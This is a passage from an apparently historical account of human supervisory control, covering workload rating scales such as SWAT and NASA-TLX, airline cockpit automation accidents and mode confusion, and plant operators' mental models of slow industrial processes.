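The use of a second task assumes that people will put into it whatever capacity the main job leaves over. If a pilot can answer twenty simple sums a minute on the ground and eight while flying an approach, the approach has taken about 60 per cent of the pilot's capacity. Sheridan and Simpson found no fault with this theory as long as people put the main job first. But laboratory subjects often decided that the sums mattered more, and pilots in real flights often ignored them. The method can also miss a heavy workload when the two tasks draw on different mental resources. A person may do spoken sums well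 while watching a silent display, even if the watching is hard.

Second tasks are an especially poor way to measure workload in supervisory work. Neville Moray, in a chapter of Borys and Wittenberg's *From Muscles to Music* (2003), thought they were unlikely to be useful in industrial control rooms because conditions in an automated plant usually change slowly.

Bodily signals include heart rate, breathing, sweating, pupil size, brain waves and voice changes. In one NASA experiment, people steered a marker while listening for radio call signs, and the researchers recorded the brain's electrical response to each call sign. The response was larger when steering errors and reported workload were higher, but also when people were more tired, so the researchers could not tell from this signal alone whether a person was overloaded or tired. Sheridan and Simpson wrote that bodily signals vary a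 great deal, that diet or a hot cockpit can change them, and that researchers must calibrate most of them for each person.

Sheridan and Simpson also thought eye-movement recordings, like those Senders had used, worked best on the least worrying part of the job. Pilots said they had "no trouble flying the airplane itself". Sheridan and Simpson were concerned instead about the load from entering busy airspace, doubting a controller's instructions, or deciding which of two conflicting instruments to believe.

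Ratings are easy to collect, and a pilot can give a new one every five minutes or so. Sheridan and Simpson regarded the operator's own judgment as the standard for checking every other measure, since "workload" in ordinary speech means how hard people feel they are working. But people rate a task by comparing it with others they remember, so a test pilot and a novice may use the same number for different experiences. Some pilots may also feel fine when they are about to fail, though Sheridan and Simpson knew of no bodily signal that gave a better warning.

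Sandra Hart of NASA and a colleague measured workload indirectly by asking airline pilots to say when ten seconds had passed. As the pilots' other work grew harder, the intervals lengthened by about four seconds, but past a certain point they fell suddenly back to ten seconds and then lower. An accurate estimate could therefore come from an idle pilot or from one close to overload.

### The test pilots' scale

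Test pilots already had a successful scale for rating aircraft handling. George Cooper, NASA's chief research test pilot at Ames, and Robert Harper of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published it in a 1969 NASA report, *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*. Pilots had tended to judge each aircraft against the others they had flown, which made their opinions hard to compare. Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* describes the scale as the industry's standard for judging handling.

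The pilot reaches a number from 1 to 10 by answering short questions. In the version that Sheridan and Simpson reprinted, they run as follows:

1. Can the pilot control the aircraft? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Is it acceptable for its mission? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is it good enough without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then chooses among three descriptions. An aircraft gets a 4 if it has an annoying fault that the pilot can easily make up for, and a 6 if it needs the pilot's best efforts to perform acceptably. The scale therefore measures, in part, how hard the pilot has to work to get a given result. Test pilots learn what the numbers mean by flying special aircraft whose stability engineers can change, so they have felt how an aircraft rated 7 handles.

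Sheridan and Simpson wanted a similar scale for workload. They could not use the original because a pilot's workload falls with practice even though the aircraft's handling does not change.

### Time, uncertainty and stress

Researchers first had to settle what they were rating. NATO held a workshop on the question at Mati, Greece, in 1977, and Moray edited its papers as *Mental Workload* (1979). In one of them, Sheridan and the Dutch engineer Henk Stassen drew the operator's control loop and marked six places where a researcher might locate workload, including the demands of the task, the operator's thinking, the operator's emotions and the resulting performance. Sheridan and Simpson ruled out task demands and performance as definitions because two pilots can do the same job equally well while one feels great effort and the other none.

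For their own scale, they sorted a pilot's tasks by how long each could wait. "Operating" tasks, such as answering a controller, cannot wait. "Monitoring" tasks, such as scanning the instruments, can wait about a minute, and "planning" tasks, such as working out the landing speed, can wait longer. The rating depends on how often tasks interrupt one another. A rating of 1 means there are no interruptions. At 4, most planning tasks are interrupted and idle moments are rare, and at 10, the pilot has too little time to do everything. An observer with a video of the flight could count the interruptions, so this rating relied less on the pilot's feelings than most.

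The scale covered only time pressure. When Sheridan and Simpson listed the words people use about workload, they found two other groups, one about uncertainty and planning and the other about psychological stress, such as risk, confusion and anxiety. They drafted a ten-point scale for each, because the three can occur in very different proportions. A crew circling an airport with an unexplained warning light may have plenty of time but a great deal of uncertainty. The reverse may be true of a routine landing at a busy airport.

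### SWAT

In the early 1980s, researchers working for the US Air Force turned these three dimensions into the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). They replaced uncertainty and planning with mental effort, and gave each dimension three levels: low, medium and high. Before an experiment, each person sorts 27 cards, one for each combination of levels, from the least workload to the most.

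A computer then uses conjoint analysis to give each level a number, so that the totals rank the cards in the same order the person did. For example, one person's order might produce values of 0, 20 and 45 for time load, 0, 15 and 30 for mental effort, and 0, 10 and 25 for stress. After a task with high time load, medium effort and low stress, that person's score is 45 + 15 + 0, or 60 out of 100. Someone who minds stress more than time load would get a different score from the same three answers.

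Hart and Staveland, who were developing a rival method, objected that sorting 27 cards is tedious and that three levels are too few, because most tasks fall in the middle and people avoid extremes. Scores also varied widely between people, and in some experiments the standard deviation was more than half the average. They also argued that conjoint analysis needs independent dimensions, but time pressure and mental effort had a correlation of at least 0.65 in all their experiments. That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the method requires that a person's preference for less time pressure hold whatever the levels of effort and stress. This can be true even if hurried tasks usually take more effort.

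### The NASA Task Load Index

The rival method was the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland began by asking people in many occupations which of 19 factors were related to workload. Few people rejected any of them, and more than 60 per cent treated at least 14 as equivalent to workload. The main analysis used 16 experiments, in which 247 people gave 3,461 sets of ratings on nine factors and on overall workload. The tasks ranged from mental arithmetic to simulated flight. Hart (1986) reports in the manual, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, that the whole three-year programme included more than 40 experiments.

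The highest average workload ratings came from POPCORN, a simulation of supervisory control. Each task was a group of small elements that moved about in a box on a screen and "popped" out when the operator dealt with them. The operator decided which task to do next and chose a function with a pen, and automatic subsystems carried it out. Delay brought penalties, such as extra operations or faster arrivals. People rated the workload higher than that of the simulated flights, although the computer did most of the work.

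Before the experiments, people had picked time pressure as the factor most relevant to workload. In the ratings, time pressure accounted for only 36 per cent of the variation in overall workload, while task difficulty accounted for 69 per cent. But few of the experiments had varied time pressure. In POPCORN, which did, time pressure accounted for 55 per cent. Hart and Staveland concluded that the sources of workload depend more on the task than on a person's general idea of workload, and that a good score should reflect this.

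They reduced the nine factors to six scales, partly so that people could answer during real work. They called the merging of mental and physical effort into one scale "an arbitrary decision". After a task, the operator rates each of the six from 0 to 100. The operator then goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. The score is:

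W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Each r is a rating and each w is the weight for that scale. Here are possible answers from an operator who has just dealt with an alarm in a control room:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
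| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 980 |

The weighted score is 980/15, or 65, and the plain average of the six ratings is 310/6, or 52. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the plain average but has no weight in the score. Any supervisor at a desk will rate physical demand low, so the choice between the two methods matters more for such jobs than for manual ones.

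Hart and Staveland tested the final version on six men doing thirteen kinds of task. As POPCORN got harder, average performance scores fell from 700 to 200 and workload ratings rose from 47 to 73. In a separate test, people who rated the same tasks again four weeks later gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.83. The six scales also accounted for at least 78 per cent of the variation in overall workload ratings in each group of tasks. But both sets of ratings came from the same people, and Hart and Staveland acknowledged that no objective standard of workload exists to check either against.

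### When ratings and performance disagree

In 1988 Yei-Yu Yeh and Wickens described when workload ratings and performance disagree. Ratings depend strongly on how many things a person has to do at once, while performance suffers most when tasks compete for the same resource. Two easy tasks together can therefore feel harder than one difficult task, even though people do worse on the difficult one. A designer who relied on ratings alone might reject the display that gives the best performance.

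People may also keep up their performance by trying harder, which raises their workload rating while the results stay level. Or they may drop some tasks or lower their standards, as Tulga and Sheridan's subjects apparently did when they reported less load after falling behind. The result may also affect the rating, since people who have just failed at a task tend to remember it as harder.

These disagreements raise doubts about whether workload is a single thing. If it were, the workload measured by ratings, heartbeats and second tasks should rise together when a job gets harder. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which it does not. Some researchers conclude that "workload" is only a convenient summary of whatever a particular scale measures, so scores from different scales are not interchangeable. Others think workload is real and each method measures part of it. Hart (2006),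 in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, treats the disagreement as the reason for measuring workload at all. Operators may perform well under unacceptable strain, and a designer needs to know about both the performance and the strain.

### How researchers use TLX now

Babaei and colleagues report that Hart and Staveland's chapter has over 19,000 citations, and that TLX has become the standard workload measure in research on human-computer interaction. The scale has spread from cockpits to cars, operating rooms, power plants and mobile phones. They also cite a suggestion that NASA's name partly explains its popularity, since researchers tend to choose scales that others already use.

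Many TLX users leave out the weights. Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared weighted scores with plain averages and found the plain average sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equal, "so it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues favour the plain average, partly because a 1991 analysis found that TLX scores varied less than single ratings because of the averaging, not the weighting. Those who use weights don't always follow the 1988 chapter's recommendations. Hart's review describes people choosing weights at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload. Hart and Staveland had found that approach too insensitive and replaced it with weights for the specific task.

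A score on its own is hard to interpret. One review of 556 papers found an average of 42, though averages differed by type of work. Nobody has established a "redline" above which workload is too high, and Hart thought the field was a long way from one. A score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in workload.

Researchers still disagree about whether the six scales measure one thing. Users often point out that scores on the scales rise and fall together, and Hart takes this as a sign that they all reflect the same underlying workload. Critics reply that a single number does not show which resource a task has used up. The correlations cannot resolve this disagreement, because tasks that are hard in one way tend to be hard in others.

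In an experiment with a typical computer task, Babaei and colleagues compared TLX with a 17-scale questionnaire built on Wickens's theory. They found little evidence that the two agreed or that either was sensitive to the differences designers care about. This is a good reason to be cautious about using TLX to choose between two similar screens. It is weaker evidence about large changes in load, like those in POPCORN, which TLX ratings did follow. Moray considered TLX and SWAT the two best validated rating methods.

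Definitions have not converged either. Longo (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, counted 68 of them, according to Babaei and colleagues, and offered another.

### Too little to do

Most of this research concerned overload, because an overloaded pilot can crash. Supervisors usually have too little to do, but Moray noted that researchers had paid little attention to this underload. Later researchers argued that performance is best at a moderate workload and suffers at either extreme.

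TLX detects underload poorly. The low end of its frustration scale is for people who feel "secure, gratified, content, relaxed and complacent", so an operator who has stopped paying attention gets a lower score than one who is worried. Low activity does not always produce a low score, either. The average scores were 12 and 15 in two studies that asked people only to wait, but people who have to watch for rare signals, as in Mackworth's clock test, can report very high workload, apparently because staying alert through boredom is hard work.

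Averages also hide the sudden change that worried Sheridan and Simpson. Suppose an operator's workload is 15 for 110 quiet minutes and 90 for a ten-minute emergency. The average over the two hours is about 21, which would suggest an easy shift. Sheridan and Simpson had defined effort over a moving window, and pointed out that the result depends on the window's length. With a ten-minute window, the same shift peaks at 90. Airline pilots later reported, similarly, that automation made the quiet parts of a flight quieter and the busy parts busier.

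## Automation in airline cockpits, 1972 to 1990

Airline pilots were among the first to spend most of their working day supervising automation, and they became the best studied. Airlines let researchers ride in the cockpit, and flight recorders showed what the crew and the autopilot had done before an accident. The recorder on the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body jet that Eastern Air Lines began flying in 1972, gave investigators 62 different measurements after the type's first fatal crash.

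### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Flight 401 from New York was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. The pilots lowered the landing gear, but the green light to confirm that the nose wheel was locked in place did not come on. They broke off the approach and climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed. These are the main events in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973):

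- At 11:37:24 p.m. a slight jolt started the aircraft downwards, and it lost 100 feet before a pilot raised the nose. At about that moment the captain was sending the second officer below the cockpit to look at the nose gear.
- At 11:39:32 one or both pilots began to reduce engine power, and the aircraft started to sink again.
- At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its chosen altitude. Nobody mentioned it. The captain and first officer had been discussing the cover of the light, which had jammed when the first officer tried to put it back.
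- At 11:41:40 an air traffic controller, who had just seen a height of 900 feet on the radar display, asked "how are things comin' along out there?" The display often showed wrong heights for a moment, so the controller did not mention the figure.
- At 11:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades.

Both bulbs in the light had burned out. The crash killed 101 people, two of whom died of their injuries more than a week later.

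The autopilot was still on when the aircraft hit the ground, but it was no longer holding an altitude. When a pilot selected "altitude hold", it kept the aircraft at a set height. In its basic mode, control wheel steering, it kept the nose at whatever angle the pilot had last set with light pressure on the control column. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the column, depending on which of two computers was in use, switched it from altitude hold to control wheel steering. The engage lever did not move and no alarm sounded, but a small light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels.

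The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the column while turning to speak to the second officer. With the nose held at a fixed angle, the aircraft sinks if a pilot reduces power. The NTSB concluded that one or both pilots had probably pulled back the throttles because the aircraft was flying too fast, relying on the autopilot to hold altitude. Eastern did not allow its crews to use control wheel steering, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved.

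The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. The altimeters were working, and either pilot could have read them at any time. The NTSB also criticised the captain for not making sure that one pilot was always watching the flight, and warned that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable. This explanation is correct but does not cover why three trained pilots all failed to look, or whether a different design would have made them look.

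### Who watches whom

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami studied cockpit automation with the engineer Renwick Curry while visiting NASA's Ames Research Center, where Curry worked. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that small, cheap computers let designers automate almost any cockpit task, so designers now had to decide whether they should. Airlines had strong financial reasons to automate. By one analysis of a large US carrier, a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 per cent, and automatic control could easily save that much.

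Wiener and Curry pointed out that cockpit automation includes alarms, although people usually use the term for autopilots. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor a computer, while an alarm automates monitoring, so that a computer checks the pilot. A designer can choose how much of each to automate. A pilot who does both jobs faces high workload and fatigue, and one who does neither faces boredom, complacency and a loss of competence. On Flight 401 the autopilot had control, and the only automatic warning before the last two seconds was a half-second chime.

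The ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, illustrates the benefits of automatic monitoring. The NTSB had pressed for such devices after Flight 401, and Congress required them in 1974. Wiener and Curry reported a large drop in the kind of crash the system was designed to prevent, though pilots complained about frequent false alarms.

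Other cases show how automation could cause errors:

- **Setting up.** An inertial navigation system works out an aircraft's position by measuring every movement from a known starting point. One crew typed in a northern latitude while parked in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the computer noticed until after take-off, and the crew had to fly back because they could not reset the system in the air.
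- **False alarms.** In 1976 a warning of an imminent stall, or loss of lift, went off as a Texas International DC-9 was lifting its nose for take-off at Denver. The speed was normal and the warning false, but the crew braked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.
- **Ignored alarms.** In 1978 the captain of an Allegheny Airlines jet continued a landing at Rochester, New York, through three ground proximity warnings. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and overran the far end.
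- **Failures that lead people into errors.** On some propeller aircraft, a device turned a failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind so that the crew would not shut down the wrong engine. In 1979 a broken hose triggered it on a healthy engine shortly after take-off from Los Angeles. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

Both Denver pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, yet Wiener and Curry thought they probably had little choice but to believe this one. If a real stall threatens one take-off in ten million and the warning sounds falsely in one in a hundred thousand, only about one warning in a hundred is real. A pilot moving at 150 knots has no time to find out whether the warning is real. Adding alarms creates more such cases. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the newer 747 had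 455.

The evidence that automation eroded flying skill was weaker. Copilots on the highly automated wide-body jets often moved to older, smaller aircraft when they became captains, and instructors noticed that their flying had deteriorated. Some copilots had seen this in themselves and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. One training manager said that some good first officers became inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the L-1011, and that the airline doubled part of their training when they moved back. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident attributed to lost skill.

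Wiener and Curry based their guidelines on these cases. Pilots should be able to see easily what an automatic system is doing and whether it is working properly. The system should do the job the way its users would, because many pilots would not use an autopilot function that waggled the wings. Designers should prevent peaks in workload, because pilots attend to urgent tasks before monitoring. Pilots should have meaningful duties when automation leaves them little to do. Airlines should train and test them in monitoring as well as flying, and the training should cover every alarm and many combinations of alarms. Wiener and Curry admitted that the guidelines were too general to serve as specifications and that some conflicted.

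### What pilots of the new aircraft reported

NASA then studied pilots as they moved to more automated aircraft. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) covered the Boeing 767, whose pilots could type a whole route into a flight management computer and have the autopilot follow it. A NASA observer attended ground school at three airlines, interviewed about 20 pilots and 8 instructors, and rode on about 40 ordinary flights. The study also collected 102 usable questionnaires in 1983 from pilots, half of whom had no more than 100 hours on the aircraft.

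| Statement | Agreed (%) | Disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I hand-fly part of every trip to keep up my skills | 87 | 9 |
| Pilots who overuse automation will see their skills suffer | 80 | 15 |
| I am concerned about losing my own flying skills | 63 | 29 |
| Sometimes the automatics take me by surprise | 62 | 30 |
| Automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to watch | 53 | 37 |
| Automation reduces overall workload | 47 | 36 |

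Most pilots liked the aircraft, and 86 per cent enjoyed flying it more than older types. They were almost evenly split on workload. Curry reported no sign of lost skill, but the study was a survey of pilots' opinions and did not test their flying, so it could hardly have detected any.

A quarter of the pilots in the study described confusion about how the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power, worked together. In one surprise that nearly every 767 pilot seems to have met, a crew is climbing steeply after take-off towards a low altitude limit, say 5,000 feet. The engines are at climb power and the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose. About 1,500 feet below the limit, the autopilot starts using the nose to level off at 5,000 feet, and the autothrottle starts using the engines to hold the speed. If a controller then clears the aircraft to 10,000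 feet and the pilot dials that in, the aircraft still levels off at 5,000 feet and the engines throttle back.

The observer saw this on at least four flights, and each time it surprised both pilots. Researchers call this mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstands what the mode does. Flight 401 was an extreme example. The 767's altitude dial showed the number the pilots had just selected, but to know that the aircraft would ignore it, they had to notice the mode change and understand what it meant.

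Curry thought a display of the mode's target might help. A pilot who sees "SPD" knows that the autothrottle is controlling speed, but "throttle: 250 knots" would also show why the engines have just powered up. The pilots' own responses often made matters worse. On at least six occasions the observer saw a pilot become less sure of what was happening after trying to correct the automation by choosing new modes or typing new values. Curry recommended training pilots to turn everything off, fly by hand, and switch the systems back on one at a time. Instructors had been rewarding the opposite habit, because their job was to teach pilots to use the equipment.

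Alarms did not always reveal a problem early. In one incident the autopilot changed modes without a command from the crew, and the aircraft gradually lost speed. No warning sounded until the aircraft was close to a stall, when, in the pilot's words, "all hell broke loose". For a few seconds the pilot kept thinking of reasons the speed indicator might be wrong. Curry suggested alarms that would signal an unfavourable trend earlier, though these would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

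In *Human factors in cockpit automation*, Wiener (1985) studied two groups of pilots moving to the DC-9-80, an automated version of the DC-9. All of them were highly experienced on older DC-9s, so the study could examine the effect of the new digital autopilot, autothrottle and automatic brakes without the complication of an unfamiliar type of aircraft. A larger project followed for the Boeing 757, which is narrower than the 767 but has a similar cockpit. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) studied crews at two US airlines for three years, using a questionnaire with 36 statements about automation. A glass cockpit has screens in place of most of the dials.

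The 757 pilots were also enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. More than half still reported surprises after a year or more on the aircraft, which suggests that Curry's results were not due only to the 767 being new. These were the opinions of volunteers, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues. The observed flights are better evidence, though there were few of them.

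### Clumsy automation

The workload answers make more sense when each phase of flight is considered separately. Summarizing the 757 research in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener noted that automation could raise or lower workload, and that pilots spent less time looking out of the window near airports, where other aircraft are most likely to be. He called automation "clumsy" when it reduces the pilot's workload in the quiet parts of a flight and adds to it in the busy ones.

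During the cruise, the flight management computer steers, calculates fuel and needs almost no attention. But if a controller assigns a different runway shortly before landing, the pilot has to look down, delete the old approach and enter a new one. Twenty of Curry's 102 pilots complained that the computer responded too slowly, usually in this situation.

Automation can lower a pilot's average load while making the busiest part of the flight harder. Suppose a pilot works at 30 per cent of capacity during five hours of cruising and 80 per cent during a half-hour approach, and automation changes these figures to 10 and 90 per cent. The average load over the flight falls by half, from about 35 per cent to about 17. But by the queueing formula in the previous section, the average number of tasks in hand during the approach rises from four to nine.

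Part of the clumsiness came from training. The 767's designers told Curry they had expected last-minute changes and had provided a way for pilots to obey the controller at once and update the computer later, but Curry heard no instructor explain it. Wiener found that 757 training, though good overall, put too much emphasis on automation and too little on basic flying.

*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* tested whether the glass cockpit improved crews' work as a whole. Airline crews flew a simulated mission in either a traditional DC-9-30 or the MD-88, a glass-cockpit version of the same aircraft. The differences were generally small, but all of them favoured the older DC-9, whose crews also rated their workload lower. A single simulated mission cannot measure fuel savings or rare accidents, but these results are hard to reconcile with a claim that automation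 had lightened crews' work in a demanding flight.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on its way to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines now pushed harder than the right ones, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot flying by hand would have felt this and pressed the left rudder pedal.

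The autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise, so it turned the control wheel to the left. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to keep the wings nearly level. Meanwhile, the crew was trying to restart the engine and deal with the falling speed. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, it could turn the wheel almost no further, and the aircraft was already banking to the right. The aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes before the captain regained control. The crew landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing, and two people were seriously injured.

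US investigators blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The accident clearly resembled that of Flight 401, but Flight 401's autopilot had stopped doing the task the pilots had given it, whereas Flight 006's continued for as long as it could, so the aircraft's behaviour kept looking almost normal.

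### Too much automation or too little feedback

The psychologist Donald Norman (1990), in *The "Problem" with Automation*, used Flight 006 to argue that critics should have blamed the lack of feedback from the autopilot. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to the autopilot in one case and to the first officer in another. The captain is equally removed from the flying in both cases, but a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further to the left would soon say so, whereas the autopilot compensated silently. Norman concluded that designers should make automatic systems continually show what they are doing and how hard they are working to do it.

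Norman's other example was a jet with a fuel leak in one wing. The autopilot balanced the aircraft as the wing became lighter, and the crew confirmed the problem only after the captain noticed that the control wheel was tilted and had the autopilot switched off. The tilted wheel was a form of feedback that both pilots could see, but nothing drew their attention to it.

In *Beyond the Sterile Cockpit* (1985), Wiener rejected the usual advice that people should monitor automatic devices, and argued for returning them to a more active role, with computers supporting their decisions. One proposal was an "electronic cocoon", in which the crew could fly as they liked within wide limits and the computer would warn them as they approached the edge. This reverses the roles on Flight 401, since the crew has control and the computer monitors.

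Flight 401 is a difficult case for both sides. The crew had altimeters, a chime and a light that went out, so more displays of the same kind might have made no difference. A pilot flying by hand would probably have noticed the descent, which supports Wiener. But the crew engaged the autopilot because they had a fault to investigate, and flying by hand would have taken one of them away from that. The NTSB's answer was to assign one pilot to watch at all times, which requires neither a better display nor less automation.

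Laboratory results also give some support to both positions. In experiments published around 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that people who steered a simulated system themselves detected a change in its behaviour faster than people who watched an autopilot steer it. This favours keeping pilots active, but much of the advantage seems to have come from the feel of the control stick, which is feedback in Norman's sense. Flying by hand gives a pilot information and a reason to attend to it, and an autopilot usually removes both.

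Charles Billings, a physician who had helped to set up NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation incidents, included both ideas in a set of principles. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, started from the fact that the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The rest of the argument concerns the machines:

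- Pilots must be able to monitor the automatic systems.
- The systems must therefore behave predictably.
- The systems must also monitor the pilots, since people make mistakes too.
- Each party must know what the other intends to do.

The last principle requires the most beyond a good display. On the 767, knowing the selected altitude did not help a pilot who did not know that the autopilot would still level off at the previous one. The principles give designers sensible questions to ask, but Billings did not say how much involvement is enough, which was the point in dispute.

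### Mode confusion since 1990

In April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, unintentionally selected the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing. The crew engaged the autopilot and pushed the nose down to continue the landing, while the autopilot moved the horizontal tail to raise the nose. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed modern cockpits after this and other accidents, and the aviation journalist David Learmount reported that the agency gave mode confusion as the prime example of an accident waiting to happen.

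Nineteen years later, pilots of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 lost track of the automation's modes on the approach to San Francisco. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) recounts the sequence from the accident report. The pilot wanted to descend faster and chose flight level change mode. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the system began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which switched the autothrottle into a mode that did not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft slowed and struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

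Curry had listed flight level change as a confusing feature in 1983, though for a different reason. Sheridan saw a case for more training in how such modes work, but also asked whether some automation was too complex for busy operators to understand.

Surveys support this, though they do not show that pilots dislike automation. Hutchins (1999) put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots at another airline and found them even more positive about automation than Wiener's pilots. However, they agreed more strongly that programming the computer distracted them from flying, perhaps because of company policy or because denser air traffic forced them to reprogram more often. In interviews published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), airline pilots said that mode changes were a frequent source of error. One coped by "treating the automation like a bad copilot", which is close to Norman's comparison,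 except that the suspicion had to come from the pilot.

Testing pilots' understanding gives stronger evidence than asking for their opinions. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had done something unexpected. Depending on the event, 19 to 86 per cent explained it completely and correctly. Pilots evidently understand some modes well and others badly, so a general course in automation may miss the ones they need to learn.

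The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, bear on the dispute between Norman and Wiener. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused a system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals to push the nose down repeatedly. The system worked only when the autopilot was off, so the pilots were flying by hand, but that did not protect them from automation they knew too little about. Billings's requirement that pilots be informed applies even more clearly to these crashes than it did in 1991.

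### Flying by hand

Later research supports the early worries about manual skill but changes their emphasis. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds tended to wander during automated flight did worse at these tasks.

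In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall in the four minutes or so before it hit the sea. All 228 people on board died. Handling an aircraft at high altitude without reliable speed readings is hard, but the crew's main failure was not understanding what the aircraft was doing. Wiener and Curry's guideline on monitoring fits that failure better than their remarks on deteriorating handling skills.

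These findings complicate the remedy that Curry's pilots had chosen, which was to hand-fly part of each trip. Hand-flying maintains the skill that lasts best without practice. It also does little to maintain navigation skills if the pilot keeps using the map display and the flight director, an instrument that shows which way to steer. Many of Curry's pilots hand-flew with the flight director on.

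In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to encourage manual flying in normal operations. AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014) describes an expert group's work on pilots' reliance on cockpit technology. The group's recommendations covered manual flying and awareness of autopilot modes. In 2022 the FAA issued guidance that treats manual flying, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of the single job of controlling the aircraft's path.

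## Plant operators' mental models and Rasmussen's framework, 1974 to 1986

Operators of power stations and chemical plants also supervise automatic equipment, but the processes they control usually change much more slowly than an aircraft does. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied a steelworks task in which operators took only nine or ten control actions an hour. She pointed out in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (1974) that the speed of human movement, which limits a pilot or a driver, hardly matters at that pace. The hard part for the operator is following several slow changes at once and deciding what to do about them.

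The effect of an action may also appear much later and in a different place. In a paper mill that John Beishon studied, a change at the start of the line reached the finished paper four minutes later and 50 yards away. With a lag that long, the stability equation for manual control limits ω to about 0.0065 per second, so an operator who kept correcting more than about 40 per cent of the visible error per minute would make the paper worse and worse.

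Operators also can't see much of the process, such as the inside of a running reactor, so they have to infer its state from pressures, temperatures and flows. Borys and Wittenberg note that workers who moved from their machines to a central control room lost the sounds, vibrations and smells of the process. Senders's students had six dials to watch, while a nuclear control room had hundreds of indicators and alarms.

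### Thinking aloud

Ted Crossman and John Cooke published an early experiment on controlling slow processes in 1962. Their subjects had to bring a bath of water to a set temperature and hold it there by adjusting the heating. Beginners reacted to the temperature they saw, and the water repeatedly overshot the target. With practice, they made a few well-judged changes and let the water settle. Cooke also had subjects think aloud, and their comments suggested that they were predicting the temperature from some internal idea of how the bath behaved. Other researchers proposed models of this behavior, and Umbers (1976) reviewed several of them in a thesis on process control.

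Bainbridge's steelworks task required more complicated predictions. The electricity board allowed the works a fixed amount of power in each half-hour and charged heavily for any excess, but leaving power unused meant making less steel. The operator divided the power among five furnaces, which were at different points in a five-hour cycle and needed different amounts at each stage.

Suppose the allowance averages 50 megawatts over a half-hour and the furnaces draw 60 for the first fifteen minutes. Although they are over the average, cutting the power would slow the steelmaking unnecessarily if a furnace using 20 megawatts is about to finish a stage and stop drawing power. The total will then fall to 40 for the remaining fifteen minutes, and the half-hour will average exactly 50.

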